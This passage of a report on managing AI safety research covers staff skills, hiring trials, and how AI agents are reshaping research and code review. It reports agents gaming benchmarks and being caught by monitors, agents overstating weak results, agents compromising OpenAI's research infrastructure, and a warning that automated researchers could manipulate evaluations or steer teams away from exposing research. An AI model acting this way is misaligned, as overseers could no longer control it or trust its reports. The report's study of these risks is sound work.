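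The right choice also depends on how long an employer would have to wait for someone who already knows the field. Suppose an organisation needs a programme manager for the next two years. If a newcomer takes four months to learn the field and has a 60% chance of ever learning it well enough, hiring one produces 0.6 × 20 = 12 useful months on average, so waiting is better only if someone who knows the field would arrive within a year. If learning takes three weeks and 95% of newcomers manage it, waiting is better only if that person would arrive within about two months. The calculation leaves out any harm a newcomer does while learning and the employer's option to replace one who isn't making progress.

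### Skills by role

No study has compared AI safety managers who have these skills with those who don't, so the table is a judgement based mainly on who makes which decisions. It divides programme managers into two groups because selecting mentors requires much more scientific judgement than running the programme.

| Role | Essential | Useful | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Research taste, threat models, deep technical knowledge, willingness to stop work | Coaching, planning, delegation | Experience of running programmes |
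| People manager | Coaching, delegation, giving honest feedback | Planning, some technical knowledge | Research taste |
| Research manager | Coaching, planning, enough technical knowledge to notice a stuck project | Threat models, research experience, willingness to argue for stopping | A distinguished research record |
| Programme manager who runs the programme | Planning, delegation, basic context | Coaching, hiring experience, threat models | Deep technical knowledge |
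| Programme manager who selects mentors | Research taste, threat models, willingness to drop a mentor | Planning, wide contacts among researchers | Day-to-day coaching |
| Programme director at a funder | Research taste, threat models, willingness to end a grant | Deep technical knowledge, planning | Day-to-day coaching |

Small organisations often combine these roles, and then one person needs both sets of skills.

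### Testing fit

Applying for a job is one of the easier ways to test whether the work suits you. The MATS manager who doesn't enjoy research says that MATS's application process gives a good sense of the work and that people who fail can apply again. They also recommend part-time trials, especially mentoring on Algoverse's AI research programme. Mentors there manage people and projects and comment on conference submissions, while other staff provide the technical expertise. Working as a teaching assistant on an ML4Good course gives practice in explaining ideas and organising people. Someone with a job in another field could learn some of the same skills by managing an intern.

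Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts and consulting work are underused. The newcomer learns about the field and meets people, while the organisation sees their work before committing to a permanent post. 80,000 Hours says such contracts can be hard to find at first, and suggests looking for them through conferences, job boards and unsolicited emails. It gives the example of Aaron Gertler, whose first role, helping to run an event, led to a referral for a full-time job. Hiring managers also find it easier to advance candidates who have written publicly about AI safety, because it is hard to tell from a CV how well someone understands the subject.

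A trial is most informative when other people judge the result. The keenest managers in the experiment overestimated themselves, so feeling like a natural "people person" is weak evidence of skill. A better test is to hold weekly meetings with two or three researchers for six weeks, then ask each of them what they did differently because of the meetings and whether they want to continue. If they struggle to name a change, the meetings probably weren't helping.

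Research taste takes longer to test. Someone could predict which project in each of many pairs will do better, then check the predictions when the results come out. Distinguishing a judgement accuracy of 0.4 from guessing would take roughly 60 pairs. This would mostly test their judgement of experiments, because research agendas take too long to produce clear results.

A six-week contract is also unlikely to show whether someone would stop a failing project. A candidate's past may be a better guide, so an employer could ask about the last project the candidate persuaded somebody to drop, how long the candidate had known it was failing, and what was lost because of the delay.

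## Managing research that AI systems carry out

Until recently, research managers supported people who wrote their own code and ran their own experiments. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks with little help, now do a growing share of that work. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that, within two to five years, agents would reduce their need for juniors to carry out technical work and increase their need for people with research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors, who originate research directions, to become more valuable within two years.

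They had already seen senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells the agent what to change, while juniors often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later.

80,000 Hours expects the use of AI systems to carry out research to raise demand for experienced managers, who would oversee AI output, train colleagues to use AI tools, and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. It gives no evidence for this prediction, and the three tasks need different people. A good project manager could probably coordinate a mixed team, but overseeing a research agent's output means judging whether an experiment was sound, which many research managers can't do.

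### How much of the work agents do

The most detailed figures come from AI companies reporting on themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of "leads": Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This role is closer to that of a capable junior than a research lead. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously.

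OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

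OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. The small share is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision to drop an agenda may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment runs to hundreds of lines.

The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Most AI safety organisations can't afford to work this way, and a small nonprofit might prefer to spend the money on another researcher.

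### Measurable problems and open questions

Agents do best when a score shows whether they have succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents that tried to reduce ten known failings of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and compared their scores on public benchmarks. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven failings that people worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

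The comparison favours the agents because they could see their results and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

They also ran an experiment more relevant to managers, comparing 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. So once a team has a good benchmark, it may gain little from having an experienced person choose which method to try first. But people had chosen the problems and benchmarks, and those choices mattered. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

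In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no built-in score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and access to computing. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

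A research manager would recognise many of the problems. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. They left more than half of their AI budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to the paper but did not change the design. They also exceeded the page limit.

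Someone with little research taste could have noticed the unspent money, the page limit and the repeated criticism. It takes more knowledge to see that a dataset is too small to settle the question. Software could also catch some of these problems, for example by counting pages. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written both. A different model failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

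### Checking becomes the constraint

When agents speed up one part of a project, the other parts take up most of the remaining time. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: two to choose a question and design the work, six to carry it out, and two to check the results. If agents carry out the work ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks. The table shows how much a manager then adds by making part of the project 17% faster, which was the improvement in the Indian textile factories.

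| What the manager speeds up | Extra output without agents | Extra output with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the work | 10% | 2% |
| Choosing and checking | 6% | 14% |

The durations are invented, but Anthropic describes the same shift in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code.

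*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that they completed each month. They reached that target in about ten months. By then, the company had three times as many changes to review but only one and a half times as many reviewers.

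| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a bug fix soon afterwards. Perhaps the automated reviews were good enough, or many of the human reviews had never been necessary. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

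Research teams have more reason than software teams to worry about cursory review of agents' work. Bad code often breaks something and then gets fixed, but if an agent wrongly concludes that a safety method works, nothing breaks, and other people may rely on the conclusion for years.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The evidence conflicts on whether they need more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no difference, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

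Reviewers can also approve work that nobody on the team understands. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit.

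A research manager could try a version that takes much less effort in a weekly meeting, by asking the researcher to explain, without looking anything up, what the agents ran and why the result supports the conclusion. The manager would need to know enough to recognise a bluff, but wouldn't have to check the experiment personally.

Managers can also control how much work reaches reviewers. According to He and colleagues, companies should set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper describing each method before seeing its results, so that a person could follow what the agents had tried and the agents couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. A well-organised manager could introduce rules like these, but senior researchers, who are already scarce,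 would still have to do the scientific checking.

### Choosing by trial

Faster execution could also improve the choice of research agenda, because a team can try more options before committing to one. Suppose a team has two years and ten possible agendas. Piloting each for three months would take two and a half years, but if agents can finish a pilot in a week, all ten take ten weeks. If the pilots raise judgement accuracy in the model from 0.5 to 0.7, and the agenda spread is 1, the chosen agenda is worth about 2.5 times the average instead of twice. Even after subtracting the ten weeks and assuming the pilots produce nothing else of value, the team's two years of research are worth about 13% more.

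That depends on the pilots being informative. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and a team that trusted such results could drop its best agenda. If the ten pilots taught the team nothing, it would be about 10% worse off than if it had gone with its first impression. A week of experiments can show whether a method detects deception in a small model, but is much less likely to show whether the method will matter for the systems that people worry about.

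When research takes less work to carry out, a poor choice of agenda is also harder to notice. A team with a pointless agenda used to produce two or three papers a year, and might now produce ten. Funders and staff could easily mistake this for success, so somebody has to keep asking what the papers are for.

### Fewer people to coach

Agents are taking over some of the help that research managers give. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A MATS fellow who once needed a manager's help to set up cloud computing could probably now ask an agent. An agent is less likely than a manager to find out that the fellow is barely sleeping or has stopped speaking to a collaborator.

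If organisations hire fewer juniors, each manager also has fewer people to help. Suppose a team shrinks from eight researchers to three who direct agents. By the 1/n condition, a manager has to raise the researchers' output by more than 33% to add more than another researcher would, compared with 12.5% before. The agents don't lower this threshold, because another researcher would direct agents too.

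AI tools may also increase how much work managers could do themselves if they weren't managing. At the software company, managers' own pull requests rose by about 86% when they adopted AI tools, more than any other group's. He and colleagues suggest that AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute again. This could let one person both manage a small team and contribute to its work, although managers in the Essex experiment often got absorbed in their own problems and lost track of their team's.

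Programme managers have the harder problem of working out how people will learn to check work they have never done. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. A fellow who hands every experiment to an agent may produce an impressive paper in twelve weeks without learning to spot a bad experiment. A fellowship could require fellows to do some of the work by hand, but they would finish less, and employers might then prefer fellows from programmes without that requirement.

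### Barriers other than intelligence

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, once AI systems are capable enough to do it. They assume that a lack of capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as the systems become more dangerous. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues instead that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that this research depends on building institutional capacity.

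If this is right, organisations need to prepare well before the critical period, since they can't hire staff, agree on how to check results and arrange secure computing in a few weeks. Managers do much of that work.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is consistent with the argument. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The models were as capable as before, but OpenAI needed better safeguards before it could continue. However, this is weak evidence about the value of research managers, because the work was general AI development rather than alignment research and the solution was mostly security engineering.

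In a study by Chen and colleagues, a few agents with one graphics processor per experiment made progress on ten safety problems, which suggests that capability was a large part of what had been missing. But the researchers first had to validate the benchmarks, hide some of the test data from the agents and build monitors to catch cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Without that preparation, some of the progress might have been fake. Many of the problems that worry alignment researchers most have no such benchmarks, and building them takes scientific skill as well as organisation.

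### Whether leading agents resembles leading people

An employer that wants someone to direct AI agents might wonder whether to look for a good manager of people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), participants led groups of AI agents and, separately, several randomly assigned groups of people. *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025), a summary from the American think tank AEI, reports 249 participants. Each group member held different pieces of the information needed to solve a problem, so the leader had to get members to share what they knew.

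Leaders' scores with the agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams. By the formula used earlier for agendas, if one of two leaders did better with agents, that leader would also be the better leader of people about 80% of the time. Successful leaders of both agents and people asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. They also scored higher on fluid intelligence, decision-making and social intelligence. In the Essex experiment, the ability to read emotions did not clearly predict success, perhaps because managers there had less need to talk.

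The agents in this experiment played human colleagues in a conversation. A research agent may instead work for days and return thousands of lines of code and a confident summary. Asking good questions should also help in directing a research agent, but the experiment doesn't show that a good leader of people would notice a flawed test.

The result may be more useful for hiring. Measuring somebody's effect on human teams means watching them lead several randomly assigned groups, which NBER's *Leadership Skills* calls complex and expensive. An AI safety organisation could instead give applicants for a manager's job an hour with simulated colleagues, which would be a better guide than asking whether they are good with people.

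### If AI systems also choose and coordinate

So far, people have done the choosing and coordinating, but AI systems may take that over as well. The trained language model described earlier predicted experiment results better than a panel of experts did. A summary by gentic.news of Anthropic's June 2026 post on AI research suggests that models are also getting better at choosing what to do next in a research session. Anthropic's best model made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, reported second-hand.

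Agents can also do some of their own coordination. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents shared results through a forum and a leaderboard so that each could build on the others' work. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%, though this compares only one run with the forum and one without. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people step in only when something looks wrong. He places Anthropic one stage below that.

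Organisations seem likely to hand coordination to AI systems first, because a team can quickly see whether agents are duplicating work. Choosing an agenda is harder to hand over. A model can learn from thousands of experiments which step tends to work next, but it has no comparable record of which agendas succeeded. Models trained on published research may also favour the approaches that are already popular in it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy were variations on one published approach. If every organisation took its agenda from the same model, they would all tend to make the same mistakes.

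AI safety organisations have another reason for caution because part of their work is testing whether AI systems can be trusted. Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher that prioritises high scores could manipulate evaluations or select only its best runs. Such a system might also steer a team away from research that would expose it. People will probably want to keep the right to decide research agendas even after AI systems give better advice than most research leads, but competition could push them to approve whatever the systems recommend.

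OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that target, someone who starts retraining for research management in October 2026 and needs seven months to learn the field and find a job would have about ten months in the role before such a system exists. They would have longer if OpenAI misses the target, or if smaller organisations take a few years to adopt the system.
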